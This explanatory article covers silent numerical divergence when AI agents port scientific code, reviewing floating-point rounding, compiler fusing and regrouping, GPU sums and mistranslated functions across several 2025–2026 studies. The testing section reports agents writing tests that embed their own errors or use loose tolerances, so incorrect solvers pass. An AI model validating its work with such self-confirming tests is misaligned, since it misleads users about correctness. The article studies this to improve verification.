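# Silent numerical divergence when AI rewrites scientific and safety-critical code

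## What is silent numerical divergence, and how do AI rewrites cause it?

Silent numerical divergence occurs when a rewritten program gives different numbers from the original without any error message or visibly wrong output. Programmers call the rewritten program a port, meaning a version moved to another language, compiler or processor and meant to compute the same thing. They compare it with the reference code, the original program with a fixed build and configuration. In a typical case, a climate model is moved to C++ from Fortran, a language common in older scientific software. The C++ version compiles, runs to the end and produces a believable map of ocean temperature, but some of the temperatures differ from those in the Fortran version.

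The problem is as old as moving numerical code between machines. It has become more pressing because AI coding agents (language models that edit files, compile programs and run tests with little supervision) now do much of the translating. *Translate Fortran to C++ with AI and RAG* (Dickman, March 2025) described a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had started with samples of 1,000 to 1,200 lines and hoped to translate some of the laboratory's tens of millions of lines of Fortran. A year later, agents were porting whole weather and ocean models. Numerical code also runs in trains, aircraft and partly automated cars, where a wrong number can injure someone (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*).

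### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Almost all of this software calculates with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a significand that holds its digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. A floating-point number can be written as x = M · 2^(e − p + 1), where M is a signed integer of at most p binary digits and e is the exponent. The precision p is 24 in single precision (32-bit) and 53 in double precision (64-bit), or roughly 7 and 16 decimal digits.

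A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so there are gaps between the values it can hold. The decimal 0.1, for example, has no exact binary form, so the machine stores the nearest value it can. The size of the gap is called the unit in the last place, or ulp. For numbers of ordinary size it is 2^(⌊log2|x|⌋ − p + 1), where p is the number of significant binary digits and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In double precision, the ulp just above 1 is 2^−52, or about 2.2 × 10^−16. It doubles at every power of two. At 10^16 it is 2, so double precision cannot represent odd whole numbers of that size.

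The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls in a gap between representable numbers. The IEEE 754 standard, published in 1985 and last revised in 2019, requires the processor to return the exact result of each basic arithmetic operation, rounded once. By default, it rounds to the nearest representable number, or to the one with an even significand if two are equally near. A single operation is therefore wrong by at most half an ulp. In double precision, that is a relative error of about one part in 10^16, as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format.

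Two processors that follow the standard will give the same result for one addition, down to the last bit. But the guarantee covers each operation separately, and the result of an expression with two operations can depend on which comes first. In double precision, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0. The exact sum in the brackets lies halfway between the adjacent double-precision numbers 10^16 and 10^16 + 2, and the tie rule rounds it to 10^16, whose significand is even. Regrouping the same terms as (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

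Every step in both versions follows the standard. The addition lost only one part in 10^16, and the subtraction was exact, but it removed everything the two numbers had in common and left the earlier loss as the whole answer. This is why Boldo and colleagues repeat the traditional warning about subtracting nearly equal numbers. Floating-point addition is commutative (a + b equals b + a) but not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Most regroupings change only the last digit or two, but a large program contains many sums, and a translator can regroup any of them.

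### Three sources of divergence

A rounding difference occurs only because two programs round the same mathematics at different points or in a different order, as when the original computes (a + b) + c and the port computes a + (b + c). Henriksson (2026), in *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics language*, found that agents often made such changes. This made some programs especially hard to translate, including HMMER, which searches databases of biological sequences. The p-values shifted slightly, which changed the order of gene lists downstream and removed some results whose p-values had crossed a cut-off. Henriksson eliminated the differences but had to give up some fast vector instructions that reorder the arithmetic.

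A change of meaning occurs when a rewrite replaces an operation with one that is defined differently. In an example from *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Fortran's ANINT rounds 2.5 to 3, while Python's np.round rounds it to 2.

A mistranslation is a wrong constant, missing term, wrong default or wrong index that the translator introduced. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of the ocean model FESOM2 in which the agent wrote 10^−9 where the Fortran has 0.1.

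Rounding differences would disappear if computers had unlimited precision, but changes of meaning and mistranslations would remain, which is why rounding differences are treated separately. A port that differs only in rounding computes the same formula as the original with an equally defensible approximation, whereas a port with a wrong constant computes a different formula. Rounding differences can still alter a result someone cares about, as the gene lists show.

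How often each occurs in AI-written code is less clear. In *InfraDev*, a 2026 benchmark in which agents develop software for running AI systems, the numerical errors were far too large to be rounding noise and came from wrong mathematics. Its developers had expected the reverse, because in their own work the algorithm is easy and matching the precision is hard. Their result does not apply directly to ports, because a translator has a working algorithm to copy. Henriksson's list of common translation errors is more relevant to ports. It includes reordered arithmetic, but also variable types that overflowed, algorithms that the agent had swapped for naive ones, and calls to the wrong one of several similar functions.

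### Why a wrong port can pass for a right one

A correct port may not match its original in every digit, because a new compiler may order the arithmetic differently, and a graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in parallel that the old machine added in sequence. People can therefore mistake a real error for harmless rounding if the error is small enough or starts small.

The problem is worse in climate models because they are chaotic, so small differences grow. Once a model no longer reproduces its old output exactly, scientists may have to decide whether a difference comes from an error or from the model's natural variability. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts then tend to resort to inspecting the results themselves, which is slow and subjective.

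Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, used an agent to move 162 kernels (single computational loops or routines) of the Japanese weather code CReSS to a GPU. They saved each kernel's inputs and outputs from a real typhoon simulation and compared the GPU results element by element, with a tolerance of one part in 100,000. Five kernels exceeded it, each in a single element. The size of the discrepancy could not show whether the agent had made a mistake, so people had to trace each one. In one kernel, a temperature had come out one ulp lower on the GPU and landed on the other side of a threshold. The team and the developers of CReSS concluded that all five differences were acceptable for that simulation, so these were false alarms, though tracing them took some labour. The comparison would not flag a mistranslation whose effect stayed within the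 tolerance, so nobody would investigate it.

Compiling the port does little to catch divergence, because a compiler checks that the code follows the rules of the language, and 10^−9 is as legal a constant as 0.1. Unit tests run one routine on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected value, so they can catch a numerical difference only on those inputs. ANINT and np.round agree on 1.5 and 2.25, so a test that uses only those values passes.

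Tests are also less reliable when the agent writes them itself. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote finite-element solvers, programs that calculate how structures deform under load by dividing them into small pieces. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and built the error into both the solver and the expected test results. The solver passed those tests but failed four of five independent benchmark checks. In other cases, the tests checked only general properties that an incorrect solver can also satisfy, or had tolerances too loose to catch meaningful errors. One solver passed its own tests and failed all six benchmark checks. These agents were writing new code, so they had no original to compare it with. A port does, which is an advantage provided that the expected values come from running the original code and not from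 the agent's reading of it.

Testing routines one at a time leaves gaps. Many scientific programs keep their data in shared variables that any routine may change, and Koldunov and colleagues consider it often impractical to test such routines in isolation. A unit test also gives the routine a correct starting state, which the full program has to produce itself. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes an AI port of the atmosphere model NICAM in which a missing initialisation step got through all the unit tests and showed only when the parts ran together. Henriksson likewise found that the tests agents generated were largely insufficient, and that real data exposed errors that had survived a systematic audit of every file.

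### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the port computes the same thing as the original, while validation means checking that the model matches the world, for instance that its simulated typhoons resemble observed ones.

Authors use "verification" and "validation" differently. Ren and colleagues call their comparisons with the original Fortran verification, while Koldunov and colleagues call similar comparisons validation. Hoshino and colleagues use verification to mean checking that AI-generated code preserves the program's expected behaviour, and validation to mean judging whether the numerical differences a GPU introduces are acceptable for the simulation. By the definitions above, all of this is verification, because the standard of comparison is always the old program.

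Scientists trust CReSS because they have developed it since 1998 and improved it by comparing it with observations. That is a reason to trust the port only if it computes the same thing. Otherwise, its users have a new, untested model with the old name. Agreement with observations cannot replace verification, because a wrong coefficient may happen to bring a simulation closer to the measurements in one season and take it further away in the next. Verification also does not make a program right, because a faithful port reproduces the original's faults. Henriksson's translations exposed at least three existing bugs, including one that could corrupt memory. In such cases, someone has to decide whether to copy the fault or depart from the reference code.

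### The scale of AI rewriting in 2026

All of these checks take human time, and agents now produce code much faster than people can read it. The best-documented example comes from outside science. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used its model Claude to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the port took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The change added just over a million lines. A reviewer reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need 35 days to read them, more than three times as long as the port took. Sumner read a good deal of the code, but left the systematic review to other copies of Claude and relied on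 Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

The port passed the whole suite on every platform before Sumner merged it, but it introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's assert, for example, evaluates its argument in every build, whereas Rust's debug_assert! drops the whole expression from release builds. One such expression also updated a data structure, so the update stopped happening in the release build that users run, though it still worked in the developers' debug build. Another regression was a placeholder constant, 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Users could see many of these faults because Bun crashed or printed something odd, but a wrong coefficient in a climate model gives users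 no such sign.

A stricter requirement is possible where the output involves no rounding. Willison (2026) reports an account of how the developer of the Ladybird web browser used AI agents to port parts of its JavaScript engine to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. From the start, the developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. That requirement is reasonable for a program that turns text into instructions, but it is much harder to meet in a program that adds up millions of rounded numbers.

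Scientific code is being rewritten at a similar pace. In the bioinformatics study, Henriksson brought 35 software packages to a usable state in 11 weeks, about 700,000 lines of Rust without counting tests and comments. Henriksson expects the packages to contain translation bugs, but the group already uses the code in production.

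## Why can the same formula give different numbers under another compiler or processor?

Porting code to a new language usually means using a new compiler, and often a new processor. Either can change the rounding, even if the translator copied every formula correctly. IEEE 754 fixes the result of each operation, but a line of source code does not fully determine which operations the processor carries out. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) uses the example of the dot product a1·b1 + a2·b2 + a3·b3 + a4·b4. A program can add the four products from left to right, add them in pairs, or merge each multiplication with the addition that follows it. Each method gives the same answer on every machine that follows the standard, but the three answers can differ.

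David Monniaux pointed out in *The Pitfalls of Verifying Floating-Point Computations* (2008) that the results of safety-critical software depend on the compiler, its options and the processor as well as the source code, so nobody can work out the exact result from the source alone.

### Fused multiply-add

A fused multiply-add (FMA) is a processor instruction that computes a·b + c with one rounding. Separate multiply and add instructions round twice, first the product and then the sum. Compilers often replace the separate instructions with an FMA, a change called contraction, because an FMA is faster and usually more accurate.

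The effect is largest when two terms nearly cancel. An example is x·x − y·y in double precision, with x and y both equal to 1 + 3·2^−28. The exact square is 1 + 6·2^−28 + 9·2^−56. Adjacent doubles in this range are 2^−52, or 16·2^−56, apart, so the last term is slightly more than half the spacing. The square therefore rounds up, and the stored product is 7·2^−56 too large.

If the processor rounds each product separately, both have the same error and the difference is 0. If the compiler fuses the first product, the processor subtracts the rounded y·y from the exact x·x and gets −7·2^−56, or about −9.7 × 10^−17. If it fuses the second product instead, the result has the opposite sign. If the program then takes the square root, it gets 0, about 9.9 × 10^−9, or NaN ("not a number", the value that marks an invalid operation), depending on the compiler.

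Here the FMA made the answer worse, because it removed the rounding error from one product and left it in the other. It helps in a single-precision example from NVIDIA, where a is 1 + 2^−23 and the exact value of a·a − (1 + 2^−22) is 2^−46. An FMA returns that value, whereas rounding the product before subtracting gives 0. When the terms do not nearly cancel, fusing usually changes only the last digit, because it removes an error of at most half an ulp of the product.

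Fusing requires a processor with an FMA instruction. 64-bit Arm processors have one, but the basic x86-64 instruction set, which compilers for Intel and AMD processors target by default, does not. Moving a program between them can therefore change its results even with the same compiler and options. Zhao (2023), in *Should -ffp-contract=off the default on GCC?*, described an application whose results changed on Arm because GCC, the GNU project's compiler, had fused operations by default. Zhao's team had to rebuild everything with fusing switched off. In another discussion among GCC developers, Florian (2023), in *Concerns regarding the -ffp-contract=fast default*, reported that some package maintainers had also switched fusing off to deal with failing tests. Others had disabled the test suites, losing a chance to catch real errors, because the failures did not occur on x86-64.

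Small changes elsewhere in the code can also affect which operations the compiler fuses. The blog post *-ffp-contract=fast* (kristerw, 2021) lists inlining (copying a function's body to the place that calls it) and loop unrolling as changes that create new opportunities for fusing. The compiler may also leave a multiplication separate if its inputs are ready long before the number to be added, because multiplying early frees a register. A port that divides the work into different functions can therefore round differently, even though each formula is the same. The option -ffp-contract=off prevents fusing in the GCC and Clang compilers, and -fmad=false prevents it in nvcc, NVIDIA's GPU compiler.

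### Reordered and vectorised sums

A reduction combines many numbers into one, as in a global sum. The simplest loop adds them one after another. Vector instructions work on several numbers at once, so a faster loop might keep four running totals, each taking every fourth number, and combine the totals at the end. This groups the additions differently, so they can round differently.

Vector instructions can change the result only if the compiler is also allowed to regroup operations. GCC allows this under the option -fassociative-math, which violates the C and C++ standards, according to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*. Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *BMOA*, compiled small C routines with Clang and found vector instructions in 102 of 108 compiled versions, but turning vectorisation on while still forbidding regrouping changed none of the outputs.

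Regrouping changed outputs, sometimes drastically. In one single-precision sum of large and small numbers, the original order gave 61 and the regrouped version gave 992, while the exact answer was 1,952. Jiang and colleagues had chosen inputs likely to cause trouble, so ordinary sums should vary much less. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of random double-precision numbers and added them again. For lists of a million numbers, the sum changed by up to about 4 × 10^−13, and the largest relative change was about three parts in 10^15.

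A developer can prevent regrouping by leaving out -fassociative-math and any option that enables it. Intel's current C and C++ compiler allows regrouping by default, so the developer has to select stricter arithmetic.

### Parallel sums and atomic additions on GPUs

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, in groups called blocks. Typically, each block adds up its share of the numbers, and the program then combines the block totals. NVIDIA notes that changing the number of threads per block changes how the numbers are grouped in the sum. A GPU version might use 128 threads per block where the CPU version uses four threads in total, so the two versions can give different results even if each gives the same result on every run.

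Other GPU programs do not even reproduce their own results. In an atomic addition, each thread adds its number to a shared total in one uninterruptible step. This stops threads from overwriting each other's work, but the order of the additions varies from run to run. The same can happen on a CPU with OpenMP, a widely used system for running loops in parallel, because its specification does not fix the order in which partial sums combine. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one OpenMP sum ten times and got five different values, which differed only around the sixteenth digit. When they forced the loop to add in order, all ten runs agreed.

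Such small differences can still fail a strict test. Shanmugavelu and colleagues point out that some tests for CP2K, a quantum chemistry program, have tolerances as low as 10^−14, and reordering a sum can change the result by more than that. The variation also grows with the number of terms. In their tests on uniformly distributed values, it grew roughly as the square root of that number.

Adding the numbers in a fixed order removes the variation between runs. In one method that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested, each block adds its numbers in a fixed pattern of pairs and stores the total. The last block to finish then adds all the stored totals in a fixed sequence. The result no longer depends on which thread finishes first, but it may still differ from the CPU result.

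Lower precision makes the differences much larger. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) includes a sum of small positive numbers, such as 0.0008, that came to 799.969 on a CPU and 794.618 on a GPU, a gap of about 0.7%. Rounding errors in double precision could not produce a gap that large in a sum of positive numbers of any practical length, so the example almost certainly uses a lower-precision format.

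Recent GPUs have special units for multiplying small matrices. These units do not follow IEEE 754, and no compiler option fixes this. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2026) tests three generations of AMD hardware and presents software models that reproduce the hardware's results. The units differ between vendors, and between generations from one vendor, in how they round, how many digits they keep while adding and how they treat very small numbers. The paper concludes that software settings cannot make different devices agree. A port that needs identical results on two kinds of GPU would have to avoid these units.

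### Extended intermediate precision

Older x86 processors calculate with x87 instructions, which often keep intermediate results in an 80-bit format with a 64-bit significand. A value loses the extra digits when the program stores it in memory as an ordinary double. The result can therefore depend on whether the compiler kept a value in a register or moved it to memory.

The 80-bit format can hold 10^16 + 1 exactly, so the earlier example (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 1 instead of 0 if the intermediate sum stays in a register. Monniaux warned that adding a line that prints a value can change the result, because the compiler may then have to move another value to memory. In most expressions the extra precision changes only the last digit or so.

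This problem mainly affects 32-bit x86 programs, because compilers for 64-bit x86 normally use the newer SSE instructions, which calculate directly in single or double precision. It still matters for ports, because an old program's trusted output may come from a 32-bit build. GCC's -mfpmath=sse option selects the newer instructions. Another option, -fexcess-precision=standard, makes the program round where the language rules require, but GCC implements it only for C and C++, so it does not help with a Fortran original.

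### Flushing subnormal numbers to zero

Subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest positive number that a format can hold at full precision. That number is about 1.2 × 10^−38 in single precision and 2.2 × 10^−308 in double precision. Subnormals have fewer significant digits, and some processors handle them slowly, so many systems can replace them with zero, which is called flushing.

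Flushing a subnormal number to zero always causes an absolute error below those limits, but the program loses the whole value. David Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991) describes a program that checks that x and y differ before dividing by x − y. The check works with subnormals because two different numbers always have a nonzero difference, but it can fail with flushing. In single precision, 1.5·2^−126 and 2^−126 differ by 2^−127, which is subnormal and becomes zero, so the program divides by zero.

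On NVIDIA GPUs, -ftz=true turns flushing on and -ftz=false turns it off, but neither affects double precision. On a CPU, the cause can be harder to find because an option used at the linking stage can affect routines compiled without it. GCC's manual warns that its unsafe arithmetic options, when used at that stage, may add start-up code that changes the processor's floating-point settings for the running program.

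### Fast-math options

"Fast-math" options let the compiler treat floating-point arithmetic more like school algebra. According to *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (kristerw, 2021), GCC's version lets the compiler regroup additions, multiply by a reciprocal instead of dividing, ignore the sign of zero, and assume that NaN and infinity never occur. It also turns on fusing for programs in standard C.

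Applying the reciprocal rule usually loses at most one digit of accuracy. In double precision, 49/49 is 1, but 49·(1/49) comes out just below 1. If the program then drops the fractional part to get an array index, it gets 0 instead of 1.

Regrouping can disable code that relies on rounding. GCC's manual gives the expression (x + 2^52) − 2^52, which rounds a moderate positive x to a whole number because doubles as large as the sum can't hold fractions. Ordinary algebra reduces the expression to x, which removes the rounding. Goldberg gave a more damaging case, Kahan's method for accurate sums. The method adds y to a running total s to get t, then calculates the rounding error as (t − s) − y and corrects for it in the next step. In exact arithmetic that error is always zero, so a compiler following the rules of algebra may delete the correction, leaving a program that still runs but is only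 as accurate as a simple summation loop.

A program may check for NaN after a square root and stop if it finds one. A compiler that optimizes as if NaN never occurs may remove this check, and the program then continues with invalid numbers instead of stopping.

Fast-math combines so many permissions that its effect has no typical size. GCC leaves it off at the usual optimisation levels but turns it on with -Ofast. -fno-fast-math turns it off, though in GCC and Clang a developer who wants each multiplication and addition rounded separately also needs -ffp-contract=off.

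### What compilers do by default

Compilers differ in how much of this they do by default, according to their current manuals. GCC fuses as widely as it can, except in C programs compiled in a standard mode such as -std=c11. Clang fuses only within one expression, according to LLVM's *[Clang][doc] -ffp-contract options and standard compliance* (2025). Intel's C and C++ compiler goes further than either, permitting changes that can alter results, according to Intel's *Floating-Point Optimizations* (2025). It also fuses across statements, according to Intel's *ffp-contract* (2026).

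| Compiler | Fuses by default? | Regroups by default? | Option that stops fusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, C in a standard mode | No | No | Not needed |
| GCC, other C, C++ and Fortran | Yes, also across statements | No | -ffp-contract=off |
| Clang, C and C++ | Yes, within one expression | No | -ffp-contract=off |
| Intel, C and C++ | Yes, also across statements | Yes | -fp-model=strict |
| NVIDIA nvcc | Yes | No | -fmad=false |

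These defaults apply only where the target processor has an FMA instruction. On Arm, GCC may fuse one of the products in x·x − y·y by default, but with -std=c11 it rounds both products separately and returns 0 when x = y.

The result can also depend on how the translator splits the formula into statements. Suppose the port stores x·x in p and y·y in q, then subtracts them in a third statement. Clang does not fuse operations across statements, so the answer is 0, but GCC may still fuse them. A rewrite that only adds two temporary variables for readability can change the result under one compiler and not under another.

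Option names can mislead. Intel's "precise" setting forbids changes such as regrouping but still allows fusing within an expression, so only "strict" gives separate roundings. Clang's documentation used to call its own "precise" setting the default, although that setting allowed more fusing than the actual default. LLVM's developers corrected this in *Making the code compliant to the documentation about Floating Point* (2021).

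One compiler can also follow different rules for different parts of a program. Clang fuses floating-point operations more widely in code for NVIDIA GPUs than in ordinary C++. The LLVM developer tra (2016), in *[CUDA] Enable fusing FP ops for CUDA by default*, proposed the wider fusing, and a reviewer objected that it matched nvcc but not Clang's usual floating-point behaviour.

### What the language standards allow

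Fortran gives the compiler the most freedom, letting it evaluate any mathematically equivalent expression that keeps the grouping set by brackets. The compiler may compute a + b + c as a + (b + c), or replace x/5.0 with 0.2·x, but it must keep (a + b) + c as written. GCC's -Ofast option removes this protection for Fortran unless the developer restores it.

C and C++ fix the grouping, so a + b + c always means (a + b) + c. But they allow extra precision inside an expression, so a compiler may use an FMA there. A C program can forbid this with an instruction called the FP_CONTRACT pragma. Otherwise, the standard leaves the choice to the compiler, as GCC's *Floating Point* explains. Fusing operations across statements violates both standards, but GCC usually allows it by default for C++.

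Rust and Java specify floating-point arithmetic much more tightly. In Rust, each addition and multiplication rounds separately, and programmers who want an FMA have to call mul_add. Java also requires an explicit call, Math.fma. Since version 17, released in 2021, Java has required strict arithmetic everywhere, whereas earlier versions allowed some intermediate results a wider exponent range.

Translating the Fortran expression a + b + c into C++ fixes an order of addition that the original did not specify. The old executable may have used a different order, and you can't tell which from the Fortran source.

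### How the reference version of NICAM was built

The AI port of the atmosphere model NICAM shows how relaxed a reference can be. Ren and colleagues compiled the Fortran original with version 25.9 of NVIDIA's nvfortran and listed the options. Six of them affect the arithmetic:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| -fast | Turns on a set of general speed optimisations, including vectorisation |
| -Mfprelaxed | Permits less precise versions of some operations and built-in functions where they are faster |
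| -Mfpapprox | Permits low-precision approximations of division, square root and reciprocal square root |
| -Kieee | Requests strict IEEE 754 arithmetic and a more accurate mathematical library |
| -Mvect=assoc | Permits regrouping during vectorisation, which can change rounding |
| -Mflushz | Replaces subnormal results with zero |

The options conflict, because -Kieee specifies strict arithmetic while -Mfprelaxed, -Mfpapprox and -Mvect=assoc permit departures from it. It is unclear from the list alone which option takes precedence for each operation. Flushing probably matters least, because the experiments used double precision, where it affects only numbers smaller in magnitude than about 10^−308.

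Ren and colleagues compiled the C++ port with NVIDIA's nvc++ for one supercomputer and AMD's Clang-based hipcc for the other. The same source therefore produced two programs that could round differently from each other and from the Fortran version.

A port that rounds every operation strictly could thus differ from the reference because the reference is less accurate. Recompiling the Fortran without the relaxed options and comparing the two Fortran versions would show how large that effect is. If they differ from each other as much as the port differs from the reference, the port's difference is weak evidence of a translation error. The same caution applies to older Fortran programs built with Intel's compiler. In version 17.0, the default settings allowed aggressive floating-point optimisation, so a developer who set no arithmetic options still got relaxed arithmetic.

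### How often compilers and processors disagree

In *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers*, Wang and Rubio-González (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write 1,000 short numerical C programs. When a program's results differed between compilers, they could show it to the model as an example for the next program. They compiled each program with GCC, Clang and nvcc at six settings, from no optimisation without fused multiply-add (FMA) to fast-math. They then compared each pair of compilers' outputs bit by bit at the same setting.

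The outputs differed in 4,781 of 18,000 comparisons, or 26.56%. For programs from Varity, an older tool that generates code at random, the rate was 11.93%. In more than 92% of the cases where outputs from the language model's programs differed, both results were ordinary nonzero numbers, not the NaN or infinity that might have alerted a user.

Results differed most often under fast-math, in 36% of comparisons. They still differed in 22% under the most conservative setting, with FMA and optimisation switched off, probably in part because the CPU and GPU programs used different mathematical libraries. The tests also could not rule out undefined behaviour, meaning code for which the C standard prescribes no result.

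Results from GCC and nvcc differed in 35% of comparisons, those from GCC and Clang in 24%, and those from Clang and nvcc in 21%. Changing compilers on the same CPU can therefore matter as much as moving to a GPU. Clang and nvcc both build on LLVM, which may explain why their results matched more often. When Clang and nvcc results differed at ordinary optimisation levels, usually only one or two of 16 digits changed, whereas GCC and Clang results differed in about 13. GCC 9.4 and Clang 12 were already old when tested, so current versions may give different rates.

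*RAG-Based Fuzzing of Cross-Architecture Compilers* (2025) tested 152 generated programs in SYCL, a C++ system for code that runs on both CPUs and GPUs. Twelve gave different outputs or errors depending on the compiler and optimisation level, and 75 behaved differently on an NVIDIA GPU than on an Intel CPU. These counts include crashes, so the share with a silent numerical difference could be much smaller.

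Jiang and colleagues tested whether changed results were also less accurate. They ran six small single-precision routines on inputs chosen to cause rounding problems, switched on compiler options, and compared the results with a 90-digit calculation. Of 63 combinations of routine, input and option, 20 gave a different answer from strict arithmetic. Sixteen of those answers were closer to the 90-digit result and four were further away. All three changes caused by FMA improved accuracy, while regrouping and fast-math each improved some results and worsened others.

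Developers can't use these rates to estimate how often a real port will differ, because the researchers designed or selected programs to expose differences. A climate model also performs far more operations than a short test program, so it has more chances to differ somewhere. Developers can still get identical results when they control the arithmetic closely. In the forum thread *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran*, one developer reported identical bits from Intel, GCC, NVIDIA and AMD compilers, on x86 and Arm processors and on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, after also porting the mathematical functions.

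## Which operations change meaning between languages and libraries?

An operation may be defined differently in the new language, even if the port rounds every addition and multiplication exactly as the original does. For example, Fortran's ANINT rounds 2.5 to 3 because it rounds halves away from zero, but np.round, from Python's main array library NumPy, rounds it to 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even integer.

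The way a function rounds ties can change a physical result. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the electronic structure of materials, replacing ANINT with np.round changed all three components of a dipole from −4 to 4, according to Dai and colleagues. The program models a crystal as one cell repeated in every direction, and the dipole routine uses ANINT to choose the nearest copy of an atom. For a displacement d, measured in cell lengths, the usual formula is d − ANINT(d). If d is exactly 0.5, the copies on either side are equally near. ANINT rounds 0.5 to 1, so the result is −0.5, while np.round rounds it to 0, so the result is 0.5. Such a tie would explain the reversed signs, and atoms in symmetric crystals often sit at exactly half a cell.

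Newer models still make the mistake. Dai and colleagues gave two versions of Claude 50 code snippets containing ANINT or NINT, its integer-valued sibling, and had each snippet translated six times. On average, Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 of the 50 snippets (93%) and Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5 (69%). Because every snippet contained one of these functions, these are not error rates for ordinary code.

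Opus 5.5 produced another plausible translation, floor(x + 0.5). It fails for the largest double below 0.5, which is 0.5 − 2^−54 and prints as 0.49999999999999994. The exact sum is 1 − 2^−54, halfway between the neighbouring doubles 1 − 2^−53 and 1. Addition rounds this tie to 1, so floor returns 1 where ANINT returns 0. The formula also treats negative halves differently from ANINT, and it can change a whole number, returning 2^52 + 2 for 2^52 + 1.

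| Function | Where halves go | 2.5 | −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran ANINT; round in C, C++ and Rust | Away from zero | 3 | −3 |
| np.round; Python's round; C's rint by default | To the even neighbour | 2 | −2 |
| Math.round in Java and JavaScript; floor(x + 0.5) | Upwards | 3 | −2 |

A translator can replace Fortran's rounding function with `round` in C++ but not in Python. Dai and colleagues' repair drops the fractional part of x to get t, then moves t one further from zero if |x − t| is at least 0.5.

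### Other traps

The same pattern occurs in many basic operations. A programmer might reasonably write each translation below, and each agrees with the original on most inputs.

| Original | Translation | Input | Original gives | Translation gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran literal 0.1, stored as a double | 0.1 in Python or C++ | none | 0.10000000149011612 | 0.1 |
| Fortran i/j, integers | Python i//j | −7, 3 | −2 | −3 |
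| Fortran MOD(i, j) | Python i % j | −7, 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Fortran i**j, integers | Python i**j | 2, −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x·x·x | Correctly rounded pow(x, 3) | 1 + 2^−27 | 1 + 3·2^−27 | One ulp more |
| C fmax(x, 0) | np.maximum(x, 0) | NaN | 0 | NaN |
| Fortran SIGN(a, b) | abs(a)·np.sign(b) | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NumPy array | JAX array, default settings | 16,777,217 | 16,777,217 | 16,777,216 |
| Loop that adds from left to right | np.sum | Ten copies of 0.1 | 0.9999999999999999 | 1.0 |

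**Literals.** A plain decimal constant in Fortran is single precision, even if the program stores it in a double-precision variable. The programmer has to write 0.1d0 or add a type suffix to make it double precision. Python and C++ treat 0.1 as a double. The two values differ by about 1.5 parts in 10^8, which is 107 million double-precision ulps. The port's constant is closer to what the programmer probably meant, but it differs from the one the original used. GNU's Fortran compiler has an option, -fdefault-real-8, that makes plain constants double precision, so a translator needs the build settings as well as the source to know which value the original used.

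**Integers.** Fortran, C, C++ and Rust drop the fraction when they divide integers, while Python's // rounds down. The quotients and remainders differ only when the two numbers have opposite signs and the division is not exact. A negative result can cause a further error if it is used as an array index, because Python reads a[−1] as the last element. In a related case from Dai and colleagues, the Fortran section a(1:−1) is empty, but shifting its bounds to Python's numbering gives a[0:−1], which selects the first four elements of a five-element array.

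**Powers.** Compilers usually turn x**2 or x**3 into multiplications, whereas a translated program may call the library function pow. For x = 1 + 2^−27, the exact square is 1 + 2^−26 + 2^−54, and rounding removes the last term because it is only a quarter of an ulp. Multiplying by x again gives a value halfway between two doubles, which rounds down to 1 + 3·2^−27. The exact cube is about three quarters of an ulp above that result, so a correctly rounded pow returns the next double up.

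**NaN.** Programs often take the maximum of x and 0 to remove small negative values, such as a slightly negative humidity. If an earlier failure has made x NaN, C's fmax(x, 0) returns 0 and hides the failure, while NumPy's np.maximum(x, 0) returns NaN. In C++ the result depends on the order of the arguments, so std::max(x, 0.0) returns NaN but std::max(0.0, x) returns 0. The Fortran standard does not specify what MAX does with NaN, so the original program's behaviour may depend on its compiler.

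Fortran's SIGN(a, b), which returns the size of a with the sign of b, can be mistranslated when b is zero. NumPy's sign function returns 0 for 0, so a translation that multiplies a by sign(b) gives 0 instead of a value the size of a. For positive a, a translator might instead write "a if b ≥ 0, otherwise −a", which works at 0 but fails at −0, a separate floating-point value that compares equal to 0. GNU Fortran gives SIGN(2.0, −0.0) = −2 by default, while the translated test gives 2.

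**Default precision.** JAX, a Python library for GPU computing and automatic differentiation, stores numbers in single precision unless the developer turns on its 64-bit mode. Single precision cannot represent 16,777,217 (2^24 + 1). A model clock that counts seconds by adding 1 would stop after 16,777,216 seconds, or about 194 days, because each further addition rounds back to the same number.

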